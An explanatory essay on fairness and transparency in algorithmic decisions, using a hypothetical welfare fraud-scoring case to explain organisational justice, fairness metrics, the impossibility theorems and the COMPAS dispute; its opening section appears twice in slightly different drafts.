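# Justice and Transparency in Responsible AI, as People Understand Them and as Systems Implement Them

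## What justice and transparency mean in an automated decision

Public authorities, banks, employers and courts use software to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or bail. Some of this software follows rules that officials wrote by hand. Much of it consists of statistical models, which developers fit to records of past cases to predict something about a new one. Most organisations that publish principles for responsible AI say that such systems should be just (or fair) and transparent. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists mean different things by those words, and so do decision subjects, the people whom automated or machine-assisted decisions are about.

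A hypothetical case helps distinguish the meanings. A city welfare office receives more applications for income support than its investigators can check. It buys a model, trained on earlier investigations, that scores every new application for the likelihood of error or fraud. Staff withhold payment on the highest-scoring applications until an investigator has looked at them. One applicant cleans offices for two employers, and her earnings change from month to month. The model flags her application. In a letter, the office tells her only that her claim needs further checks. An investigator then visits her flat and asks who sleeps there. Six weeks later, having found nothing wrong, the office pays her in full.

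### What the applicant might object to

She could complain about the result, since she went six weeks without money she was entitled to while the office paid a neighbour with similar earnings at once. She could also complain about the process, because the model used an out-of-date employment record and nobody gave her the chance to correct it before the payment stopped. She may most resent the investigator's manner, or the letter, which gave no reason. Or she might reject the whole arrangement and argue that a city should not score people who ask it for help, even if the scores are accurate and the staff are polite.

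Workplace psychologists have names for the complaints about result, procedure, manner and reasons. Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012) recounts that their research began with outcomes. Adams proposed in 1965 that people compare what they get, relative to what they put in, with what others get for their contributions. Deutsch pointed out in 1975 that people don't always apply this rule of equity. They may think an equal split fair when group harmony is at stake, and a split by need fair when the aim is personal welfare. Distributive fairness, the fairness of who gets what, therefore depends on which rule suits the setting. Need is the obvious candidate for income support.

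Thibaut and Walker, also writing in 1975, studied legal disputes and noticed that the parties judged the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict. The parties thought a procedure was fair when it let them voice their concerns. In 1980, Leventhal extended this idea, known as procedural fairness, to any allocation of resources, listing rules that include consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability and ethicality. The stale employment record breaks the rules of accuracy and correctability, because it was wrong and the applicant could not correct it.

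Bies and Moag (1986), looking at recruitment, added that people also judge their encounter with whoever carries out a procedure, whether face to face or by letter. They called the fairness of this encounter interactional justice. Greenberg later divided it into interpersonal fairness (being treated with respect and dignity) and informational fairness (being given adequate and truthful reasons for the decision). Colquitt tested the division with a questionnaire in 2001, and a model with four separate dimensions fitted the answers of two independent samples better than models with one, two or three.

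The four dimensions are distinct but correlated. Studies that use that questionnaire tend to find correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 between them, so people who think the reasons are poor often think the procedure is poor too. But the dimensions predict different things. In a 1989 study, Folger and Konovsky asked employees of a manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise. They found that the fairness of the procedure better predicted trust in the supervisor, while the fairness and favourability of the amount better predicted satisfaction with pay.

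All of this work concerns perceived fairness, which is how fair a person judges a decision, its procedure or its maker to be. It differs from outcome favourability, which is whether the decision went the way that person wanted. Colquitt cites hundreds of studies in which the two differed. The applicant can be glad to get the money and still think the check unfair, and a man who lied on his form can resent a refusal he knows is fair.

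Applying a theory of workplaces to a welfare office calls for some caution, because a welfare applicant cannot take her claim to another city the way an employee can look for another job. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* that the framework suits any setting in which a system's decisions bind an individual. That seems right for complaints about result, procedure, manner and reasons.

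The four dimensions fit her objection to the system's existence less well, because they mostly describe how an authority decides and assume that it may decide in this way at all. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a conceptual handbook chapter whose cases include automated welfare, distinguishes the conditions under which officials settled the policy from the way a system then applies it to individuals.

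## What justice and transparency mean in an automated decision

Public authorities, banks, employers and courts use software to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or bail. Some of this software follows rules that officials wrote. Much of it uses statistical models, which developers fit to records of past cases to predict something about a new one. Most organisations that publish principles for responsible AI say that such systems should be just (or fair) and transparent. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists mean different things by those words, and so do decision subjects, the people whom an automated or machine-assisted decision is about.

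A hypothetical case helps distinguish the meanings of justice and transparency. A city welfare office receives more applications for income support than its investigators can check. It buys a model, trained on earlier investigations, that scores every new application for the likelihood of error or fraud. Staff withhold payment on the highest-scoring applications until an investigator has checked them. The model flags an application from a woman who cleans offices for two employers and whose earnings change from month to month. The office sends her a letter saying only that her claim needs further checks. An investigator visits her flat and asks her who sleeps there. Six weeks later, having found nothing wrong, the office pays her in full.

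### What the applicant might object to

She could complain about the result, because she went six weeks without money she was entitled to while the office paid a neighbour with similar earnings at once. She could also complain about the process. The model used an out-of-date employment record, and nobody gave her the chance to correct it before the payment stopped. She may be most upset by the investigator's manner, or by the letter, which gave no reason. Or she might object to the whole arrangement and argue that a city should not score people who ask it for help, even if the scores are accurate and the staff are polite.

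Psychologists who study workplaces have names for the complaints about result, procedure, manner and reasons. Their research, as Colquitt recounts in *Organizational Justice* (2012), began with outcomes. Adams proposed in 1965 that people compare what they get for their contribution with what someone else gets for theirs. Deutsch pointed out in 1975 that people may also use rules other than this one, which is called equity. They may think an equal split fair where group harmony is at stake, and a split by need fair where the aim is personal welfare. Distributive fairness, the fairness of who gets what, therefore depends on which rule suits the setting, and for income support the obvious candidate is need.

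Thibaut and Walker, also writing in 1975, noticed that parties to legal disputes judged the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict. They argued that disputants think a procedure is fair when it lets them voice their concerns. Leventhal extended this idea, called procedural fairness, to the allocation of resources in 1980 and listed rules for it, including consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability and ethicality. Using the stale employment record broke the accuracy rule because the record was wrong, and the correctability rule because the applicant could not correct it.

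Bies and Moag (1986), studying recruitment, added that people also judge their encounter with whoever carries out a procedure. They called the fairness of this encounter interactional justice. Greenberg later divided it into interpersonal fairness, which means treatment with respect and dignity, and informational fairness, or adequate and truthful reasons for the decision. When Colquitt tested the division with a questionnaire in 2001, a model with four separate dimensions fitted the answers of two independent samples better than models with one, two or three.

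The four dimensions are distinct but related. Studies that use that questionnaire tend to find correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 between them, so people who think the reasons are poor often think the procedure is poor too. But the dimensions predict different things. Folger and Konovsky asked employees of a manufacturing plant in 1989 about their latest pay rise, and found that the fairness of the procedure better predicted trust in the supervisor, while the fairness and favourability of the outcome better predicted satisfaction with pay.

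All of this work concerns perceived fairness, which is how fair a person judges a decision, its procedure or its maker to be. It differs from outcome favourability, which is whether the decision went the way that person wanted. The applicant can be glad to get her money and still think the check was unfair, and a man who lied on his form can resent a refusal he knows is fair. Colquitt reports that hundreds of studies support this distinction.

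Applying a theory of workplaces to a welfare office calls for some caution, because an employee can look for another job, whereas the applicant cannot easily take her claim to another city. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) say in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* that the framework also suits other settings where a system makes decisions about an individual. That seems right for most of the applicant's complaints.

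Her objection to the system's existence fits less well, because the four dimensions mostly describe how an authority decides, not whether it may decide this way. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter on the concepts, separates the conditions under which officials settle a welfare policy from the way an automated procedure then applies it to individuals. Her objection concerns the policy, but it may also concern the use of a machine. Some philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* think certain decisions need a human because a machine cannot appreciate their moral side. Evidence in the same entry should make them more cautious. Albright found that judges with discretion over bail departed from score-based recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, by imposing cash bail that the recommendation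 did not call for.

### What a person is due

An older idea underlies the psychologists' categories. The Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, define justice as "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* treats this as the most plausible core of the concept. The definition leaves open how to work out what somebody is due. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that there are two ways. In what he called comparative justice, a person's due depends on other people. For example, how large a slice of pie John should get depends on how many others have a claim to it. Justice is non-comparative when we need only look at John, for instance if somebody has already promised him the whole pie.

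The applicant has both a comparative and a non-comparative complaint. Her comparative complaint is that her neighbour, who has similar earnings, got his money at once. Her non-comparative complaint is that she met the legal conditions for support but the office judged her on a false record, which would be wrong even if she were the only applicant in the city. The two complaints also have different remedies. The office could remove the comparative complaint by making everybody wait six weeks, but every eligible applicant would then have a non-comparative complaint.

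Some writers use "fairness" for comparative claims and "justice" for the rest. United States constitutional law makes a similar division between the equal protection clause and the due process clause. Usage elsewhere is looser. Colquitt defines distributive justice as the fairness of outcomes, and AI guidelines tend to list the two words together. The encyclopaedia's entry on algorithmic fairness covers both kinds of complaint without arguing over the label, which is sensible because a person's complaint is the same under either name.

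The distinction matters for measurement. A fairness metric is a statistic that an auditor compares across groups or individuals to test whether a system is fair, so it is inherently comparative. If the model wrongly flags three in ten honest applicants in every ethnic group, it passes a test of equal false positive rates, even though many honest people still wait for their money. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) see a similarity between distributive fairness and demographic parity, the metric on which equal shares of each group receive the positive prediction (here, the flag). They think metrics are most likely to miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest. The paper is early conceptual work without its own data, but the point follows from what the metrics count.

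### Disclosure, explanation and justification

"Transparency" covers at least three things the office might do. It might disclose that it uses a model, which data go in, who built it, and what happens to a flagged application. It could publish this in an algorithm register, a public list in which an authority describes the algorithms it uses. It might also explain the particular decision by telling the applicant that her two employers and changing income raised her score. Finally, it might justify the decision by giving reasons why those facts warrant holding back her money.

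*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) treats transparency as disclosure, describing it as citizens' right to information about the procedures and data behind decisions that affect them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a strong case for disclosing the proxies and procedures behind decisions. It argues that disclosure improves decisions, exposes and deters bias, and lets people challenge errors. It also argues that disclosure makes it possible to explain decisions, which in turn supports accountability.

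The step from disclosure to explanation is the weaker one. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* points out that publishing source code need not make the process or its outcome intelligible. A random forest, for example, combines the results of many decision trees, so no single tree explains the final result. The office could post its entire model online without helping the applicant understand the decision. Disclosure may still help her indirectly, if a journalist or an auditor can interpret the model.

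*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) places requirements for specific explanation techniques and broader transparency requirements on one spectrum, and concludes from its case studies that explanation often does little to enable meaningful policy solutions to algorithmic harms. One reason is that a true explanation may not justify the decision. Having two employers may have raised the welfare applicant's score, but she can reasonably reply that this is no ground for treating her as a suspect.

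In her reply, she is demanding a justification. The chapter on fairness and AI describes a conception of fairness in which decision-makers owe a reasonable justification for the distinctions they draw, and notes that a data-driven system can easily appear to provide one. It quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that data science "can seemingly make any data point or attribute appear relevant", because it looks for correlations and mostly leaves causes aside. To justify the flag properly, the office would need a law that permits such checks, some evidence that applications like hers contain more errors, and an argument that catching those errors is worth the delay to honest people. More detail about the model will not supply that argument, because it is a judgement about values.

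Any of the three can occur without the others. The office might defend its policy in court without having told applicants about the model, or it might fill in every field of a public register without justifying anything. Informational fairness is most closely related to explanation and justification because it concerns the reasons a person receives, so a register entry that the applicant never sees does not improve it.

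### From a value to a mechanism

Early AI guidelines rarely had to specify which of these meanings they used. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, followed by non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) and responsibility, with 60 each, and privacy, with 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies.

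Those counts record how often a theme came up, and the themes were broad. The reviewers grouped explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under transparency, and consistency, non-discrimination, diversity, redress and access, among others, under justice. Organisations that recommended disclosure disagreed about what to disclose. Some named source code, while others named the use of data, the limits of the system or even investments in AI. The chapter on fairness and AI cites another mapping, for the Council of Europe, which found that justice and fairness varied least of all the principles across regions and cultures. The two results can both be true if organisations widely share the word but agree little on what it means.

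People have to make a principle more specific before they can act on it. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) breaks each value into criteria and connects the criteria to numerical indicators, working practices or cues that a user can perceive. A simpler sequence of four steps is enough for the welfare office. A value is the quality people want the system to have, a criterion interprets the value, a metric measures the criterion, and a mechanism enforces or reports the result.

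| Step | Justice | Transparency | How a gap can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The office treats applicants justly | The office is open about its checks | Officials and applicants mean different things by the word |
| Criterion | Honest applicants in every group run the same risk of a needless investigation | A flagged applicant can understand why | The criterion leaves out part of the value, such as the investigator's manner |
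| Metric | False positive rate in each group | Share of letters that name the main factors | The number is easy to collect and misses the point: a letter can name factors that nobody understands |
| Mechanism | A rule that suspends the model if the rates drift apart | A legal duty to send reasons | Nobody checks, or nothing happens when the office falls short |

Researchers who build questionnaires and tests would describe the problem in the metric row as one of construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. A false positive rate can be calculated accurately and still have little construct validity. People are strongly inclined to measure what is easy to count. Yurrita and colleagues observe that audits of AI systems consist mostly of quantitative checks on data and outputs, and that the specialists who run them can miss problems that arise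 only once a system is in use.

Staff at Kiva, a nonprofit whose website recommends small loans for individual lenders to fund, have tried to work through these steps with a wider idea of justice. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues held three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025 with nine employees from five departments. The concerns that came up went beyond how outcomes were distributed, so the researchers sorted them into distributive, procedural and interactional justice and identified indicators for each that Kiva could monitor. They meant the indicators to start discussions among staff about how to configure the system, which is a more modest goal than certifying it as fair, and probably a sounder one. But the participants were all employees who knew borrowers' concerns through their work, and borrowers might have chosen other indicators.

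Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. A mathematical proof can establish which metrics a system can satisfy together under stated assumptions, but not which of them the welfare office should care about. Philosophical argument can address that question by defending one criterion over another, but it cannot establish what applicants think. Interviews bring out objections that no researcher had listed, though they seldom show how common those objections are. An experiment can isolate how a change in the letter affects people's ratings of fairness, but the participants often have no benefit at stake. Technical tests can check whether an explanation matches what the model computes. Finding out whether any of this helped a real applicant requires looking at the record of deployed systems, where the stakes are real and causes are much harder to separate.

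## What fairness metrics measure and why they conflict

To check whether the welfare office's model is fair to two ethnic groups, an auditor needs to know whether the model flagged each application and whether the application was actually faulty. Statisticians call a flag a positive prediction, even though it is bad for the applicant. Sorting a group's applications by whether they were flagged and whether they were faulty gives four counts.

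| | Model flags the application | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Application is faulty | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Application is sound | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The cleaner's application is a false positive.

### The metrics and a worked example

Suppose groups A and B each submit 100 applications. In group A, 50 are faulty, and the model flags 30 of these along with 10 sound ones. In group B, 20 are faulty, and the model flags 12 of these along with 4 sound ones. The base rate, meaning the share of a group's applications that are actually faulty, is 50 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B.

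| Metric | Quantity that must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 40% | 16% |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| | and false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 75% |

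The model satisfies predictive parity because its positive predictive value, also known as precision, is the same in each group, with three in four flags correct. It meets one of the two requirements of equalised odds, since it catches the same share of faulty applications in each group, but fails the other because it flags honest people in A four times as often as honest people in B. It also fails demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whether or not the flags are correct.

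The denominators are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number whose applications are sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness instead divides by the number of people the model flagged, which gives the false discovery rate, or 1 minus the PPV. That rate is 25 per cent in both groups here, so an auditor who followed the entry's wording would miss the gap between their false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent.

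Calibration within groups applies to the score, before anybody turns it into a flag. It requires that for every score s and every group g:

Pr(application is faulty, given score s and group g) = s

Under calibration, if the model gives applications from groups A and B a score of 30 per cent, then 30 per cent of those applications should turn out to be faulty in each group. Calibration resembles predictive parity, but Chouldechova points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once somebody picks a cut-off. For example, if the office flags every score above 50 per cent, and most flagged people score 90 in one group and 55 in the other, precision will differ between the groups even though the scores are calibrated.

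Scores can also be calibrated and still be very poor. The office could give everyone in A a score of 50 per cent and everyone in B a score of 20 per cent. Those scores are calibrated, but they don't distinguish between people in the same group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes how a bank could exploit this. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, scores based on neighbourhood alone are calibrated. The bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas, much as American banks did under the illegal practice of redlining.

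### Why the numbers cannot all match

The office could close the gap in false positive rates by flagging more honest people in B, raising the false positives there from 4 to 16 out of 80. Both groups would then have a rate of 20 per cent, but precision in B would fall to 12 out of 28, or 43 per cent. Twelve more honest people in B would wait for their money, with no benefit to anyone in A.

Lowering A's false positive rate to 5 per cent is more attractive, but it also has a drawback. The model would wrongly flag, on average, 2.5 of A's 50 sound applications. To keep precision at 75 per cent, it could then correctly flag only 7.5 faulty ones. It would therefore catch 15 per cent of the faulty applications in A, compared with 60 per cent in B.

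Chouldechova's identity shows why some such price is unavoidable. Write p for the base rate and N for the number of people in a group. The group contains pN faulty applications, of which the model flags TPR × pN. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N sound applications gives the false positive rate:

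FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 20 per cent. For group B it is 1/4 × 1/3 × 0.6, or 5 per cent. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference comes only from the first, which depends only on the base rate.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) lists the exceptions: the groups have equal base rates, or the model makes no false positives. In the latter case precision is 100 per cent, the middle factor is zero, and so is the false positive rate in every group. Such a model need not be perfect, because it can still miss faulty applications. (A useless model that never catches a faulty application can also slip through.)

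Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when the groups' base rates differ. The share of a group that the model flags equals TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). With equal error rates, those shares can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the model flags honest and faulty applications at the same rate, as a lottery would. Demographic parity can coexist with predictive parity, but the true positive rates then differ. For example, if the office flagged 16 people in each group with 75 per cent precision, it would catch 12 of the 50 faulty applications in A and 12 of the 20 in B.

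*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores. It considers calibration within groups and two conditions that extend equalised odds from flags to scores. The average score for people with faulty applications must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score for people with sound applications. No scoring method can meet all three unless the data allow perfect prediction or the base rates are equal.

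The proof is short. Let x be the average score of sound applications and y the average score of faulty ones, each the same in both groups. Calibration implies that a group's scores add up to the number of faulty applications in it, so that the average score equals the base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p

In group A, where p is 0.5, this reduces to x = 1 − y. In group B, where p is 0.2, it reduces to x = (1 − y)/4. Both equations hold at the same time only if y is 1 and x is 0, so every faulty application scores 100 per cent and every sound one scores zero.

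Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the theorem's fairness conditions at once, but they do not guarantee that a particular model will. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everybody the same score, which does not help an investigator. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so neither replacing the model with experienced caseworkers nor letting it see each applicant's group would get around it.

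Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. An auditor could reasonably accept approximate equality, which leaves some room when these rates are close. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study relaxed versions of calibration and equalised odds that measure how far two distributions differ instead of requiring them to be identical.

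### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts in many American states use it in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 to their later criminal records. The reporters treated a score of 5 or higher on the 1-to-10 scale as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

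| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or above | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the tool's error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a high score. Northpointe replied that the relevant test was predictive parity, which the tool roughly passed, and other researchers found that its scores were calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy judges, who are the tool's customers, but that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals would see it very differently. Both sides calculated correctly, but ProPublica divided by the defendants who did not reoffend, and Northpointe divided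 by those who scored high. With the encyclopaedia's denominator, the "false positive rate" would be 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white ones, which would make the dispute hard to understand.

Chouldechova used her identity to show that, given the base rates in Broward County, a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. The difference in base rates doesn't fully explain the disparity in false positive rates, though it is sometimes taken to. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the identity would put the false positive rate for Black defendants at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.9. The tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again (72 per cent, against 52 per cent of the white defendants who were), and this broader flagging included more people who were not arrested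 again.

Changing the cut-off does not remove the gap. Some critics thought ProPublica's was too low and proposed counting only scores above 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cut-off as well. She also found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as great after she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge.

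Her paper estimates that holding precision at the white level of 59 per cent while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one would mean missing around 70 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to be arrested. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to equalise the error rates and let precision vary. If the true positive rate were 60 per cent and the false positive rate 30 per cent for both groups, the base rates in the table would give a precision of about 68 per cent for Black defendants and 56 per cent for white ones.

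Some of the figures in the table are unreliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported in those rates remains.

A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of offending. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" may have reoffended without being caught. If the police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, the difference in base rates partly reflects policing. The welfare office has a similar problem, because it learns whether an unflagged application was faulty only if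 somebody checks it. Unless it investigates a random sample, it cannot fill in the right-hand column of the first table.

### One threshold, different error rates

Error rates would not be easy to interpret even if the records were perfect. In the example of the two groups of welfare applicants, suppose the model estimates everyone's risk correctly from the information available. In group A, 40 people have a risk of 75 per cent and 60 have a risk of one in three. In group B, 16 people have a risk of 75 per cent and 84 have a risk of just under 10 per cent. The office flags everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent.

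This produces the counts in the worked example. The scores are calibrated and the office applies the same threshold to everyone, yet the false positive rates are 20 and 5 per cent. The rates differ because the groups have different risk distributions, with more of A's applicants at the high level.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, where a slightly higher or lower risk would change the decision. An auditor checking whether the office applies one standard would compare the people closest to the threshold in each group, but error rates average over everybody, including people far from it. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a higher false positive rate in one group does not by itself show whether the group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or simply has a higher base rate.

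To bring B's rate up to A's, the office would have to investigate some people in B with a risk below 10 per cent while ignoring people in A with a risk of one in three. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the Broward County data on violent crime, where 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25 per cent. Under this assumption, the best way to equalise false positive rates was to use thresholds of 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its discussion and the arithmetic both require this order.) White defendants would face too strict a standard, and Black communities would bear more of the risk from releasing dangerous defendants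 if most victims of violence know their attackers.

A model can have a high false positive rate for a group without having poor information about that group. In the same data, the predictions were slightly better for Black defendants. The model had a 76 per cent chance of ranking a random Black defendant who reoffends above one who does not, compared with 75 per cent for white defendants. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the scores of Black defendants, the false positive rate for that group fell. It reached the white rate only when the chance of a correct ranking had dropped to 57 per cent, not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

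The false positive rate can also change without any change in how the office treats existing applicants. Suppose it starts requiring 50 pensioners in group A to reapply every year. Their applications are all clearly sound, so the model flags none of them. The 10 honest people it flagged before still wait for their money, but A's false positive rate drops from 20 to 10 per cent.

The original gap is still harmful. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a fixed penalty, the average penalty for honest people differs between two groups by the size of the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the penalty is a six-week delay, honest applicants wait an average of 1.2 weeks in A and 0.3 weeks in B. The people in A bear that burden whether it comes from a biased threshold or a difference in risk, but deciding if it wrongs them requires a moral judgment.

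Removing ethnicity from the model's inputs would not guarantee equal error rates. COMPAS does not use race, yet its error rates differed by race. Leaving out a characteristic can also make scores less accurate. The version of COMPAS used in Broward County did not use sex, and women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60 per cent for men with the same score. The tool was therefore roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, and a metric shows such a disparity only if someone chooses to compare the groups concerned.

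### Individual and counterfactual fairness

Group statistics can match while individuals fare badly, so some researchers define fairness for individuals. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Their definition uses a measure of distance between people, which is small when two people are alike in the respects that matter for the task. For every pair, the difference in how the system treats them, such as the difference in their chances of a flag, must be no greater than the distance between them. If the cleaner has a 70 per cent chance of a flag and her neighbour has a 10 per cent chance, the system is individually fair only if the distance between them is at least 0.6.

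Individual fairness then depends on how the distance between people is defined, and nobody can calculate that distance from the data alone. The office may think the cleaner's two jobs and changing income set her apart from her neighbour because such applications contain more mistakes, while she may think they are irrelevant because she needs the money just as much. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, notes that philosophers commonly measure similarity by merit, meaning people's abilities and ambitions, and that much depends on what one takes the goal of the decision to be. Individual fairness rules out differences in treatment between ethnic groups only if whoever defines the distance has already decided that ethnicity is irrelevant.

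Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that a person's prediction be the same as it would have been had she belonged to a different group, with everything that follows from that change also changed. Editing only the ethnicity field on her form and rerunning the model is therefore not enough. If her ethnicity affected which jobs she could get, then in the imagined case she might have one employer and a steady wage, and the model might not have flagged her.

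To work this out, an auditor needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. Suppose the data show that people in A have several employers more often than people in B. Firms may be reluctant to give people in A permanent jobs. In that case ethnicity affects the score through employment, and the flag is counterfactually unfair. Alternatively, more people in A may happen to live in a district where most work is temporary, and their ethnicity may have no effect on their jobs. The flag could then be fair by this definition. The employment records fit both explanations. Further research on hiring might favour one, but nobody can observe the same woman growing up in both groups.

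### From conflicting statistics to justice

The theorems show that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, certain statistics cannot all be equal. This would make a just system impossible only if justice required all of them to be equal, and no proof shows that it does. Corbett-Davies and Goel reject that premise. They think the theorems mainly show that several flawed criteria are incompatible, and they would rather treat people of similar risk alike, whatever the effect on error rates. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that calling the incompatibility of these statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Kleinberg and colleagues themselves conclude only that almost any way of assigning risk scores will be open to a natural complaint of bias.

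The office faces a dilemma only if two of the metrics each measure something that justice requires. It then has to give up something of value, as people often must when they act on more than one principle.

The theorems also treat the circumstances as fixed, but the office can change some of them. A clearer form might prevent honest mistakes by people with irregular earnings and bring the base rates closer together. The office could also stop withholding payment while it checks a claim. The false positive rates would stay at 20 and 5 per cent, but honest applicants in both groups would get their money on time.

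## Philosophical accounts of justice in automated decisions

The impossibility theorems leave open which statistics the welfare office should equalise, if any. The answer depends on what makes a decision unjust, and philosophers and legal scholars disagree about that. Some think a score must mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. Others think justice depends on how seriously a decision-maker takes mistakes about different people, on the history of the groups concerned, on what each person is due regardless of anybody else, or on the institution that uses the model.

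Suppose the cleaner belongs to group A in the worked example. The office applies the same threshold to both groups' calibrated scores, but the model flags honest people in A four times as often as honest people in B.

### Scores that mean the same for everyone

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) defends calibration within groups and rejects the other common metrics. Hedden describes an algorithm that is plainly fair and checks whether it can violate a given criterion. If it can, fairness does not require that criterion.

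In his example, each person receives a random biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to one of two rooms at random. The algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each coin as that person's risk score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

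| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 people at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 people at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The scores are calibrated, since nine of the twelve people with a 0.75 coin get heads, six of the ten with a 0.6 coin do, and so on. Yet the algorithm fails all ten other criteria Hedden considers, including demographic parity, predictive parity and both halves of equalised odds. It fails them because the first room has more clear-cut cases. The theorems about unequal base rates cannot explain the failures, since the rooms have equal base rates. Because the algorithm treats nobody worse on account of their room, Hedden concludes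 that fairness requires none of the ten.

This leaves open whether fairness requires calibration. To show that it does, Hedden argues that if the same score corresponded to different risks in two groups, an official would have to interpret it differently depending on the person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He doubts that calibration is enough for fairness, and accepts that violating one of the other criteria may be evidence that something is wrong.

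*People are not coins* (2022) makes an obvious objection in its title, and argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects how people behave. He replies that one clear case is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. His reply works against the view that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it does not rule out the narrower view that fairness requires them between groups with a history of mistreatment.

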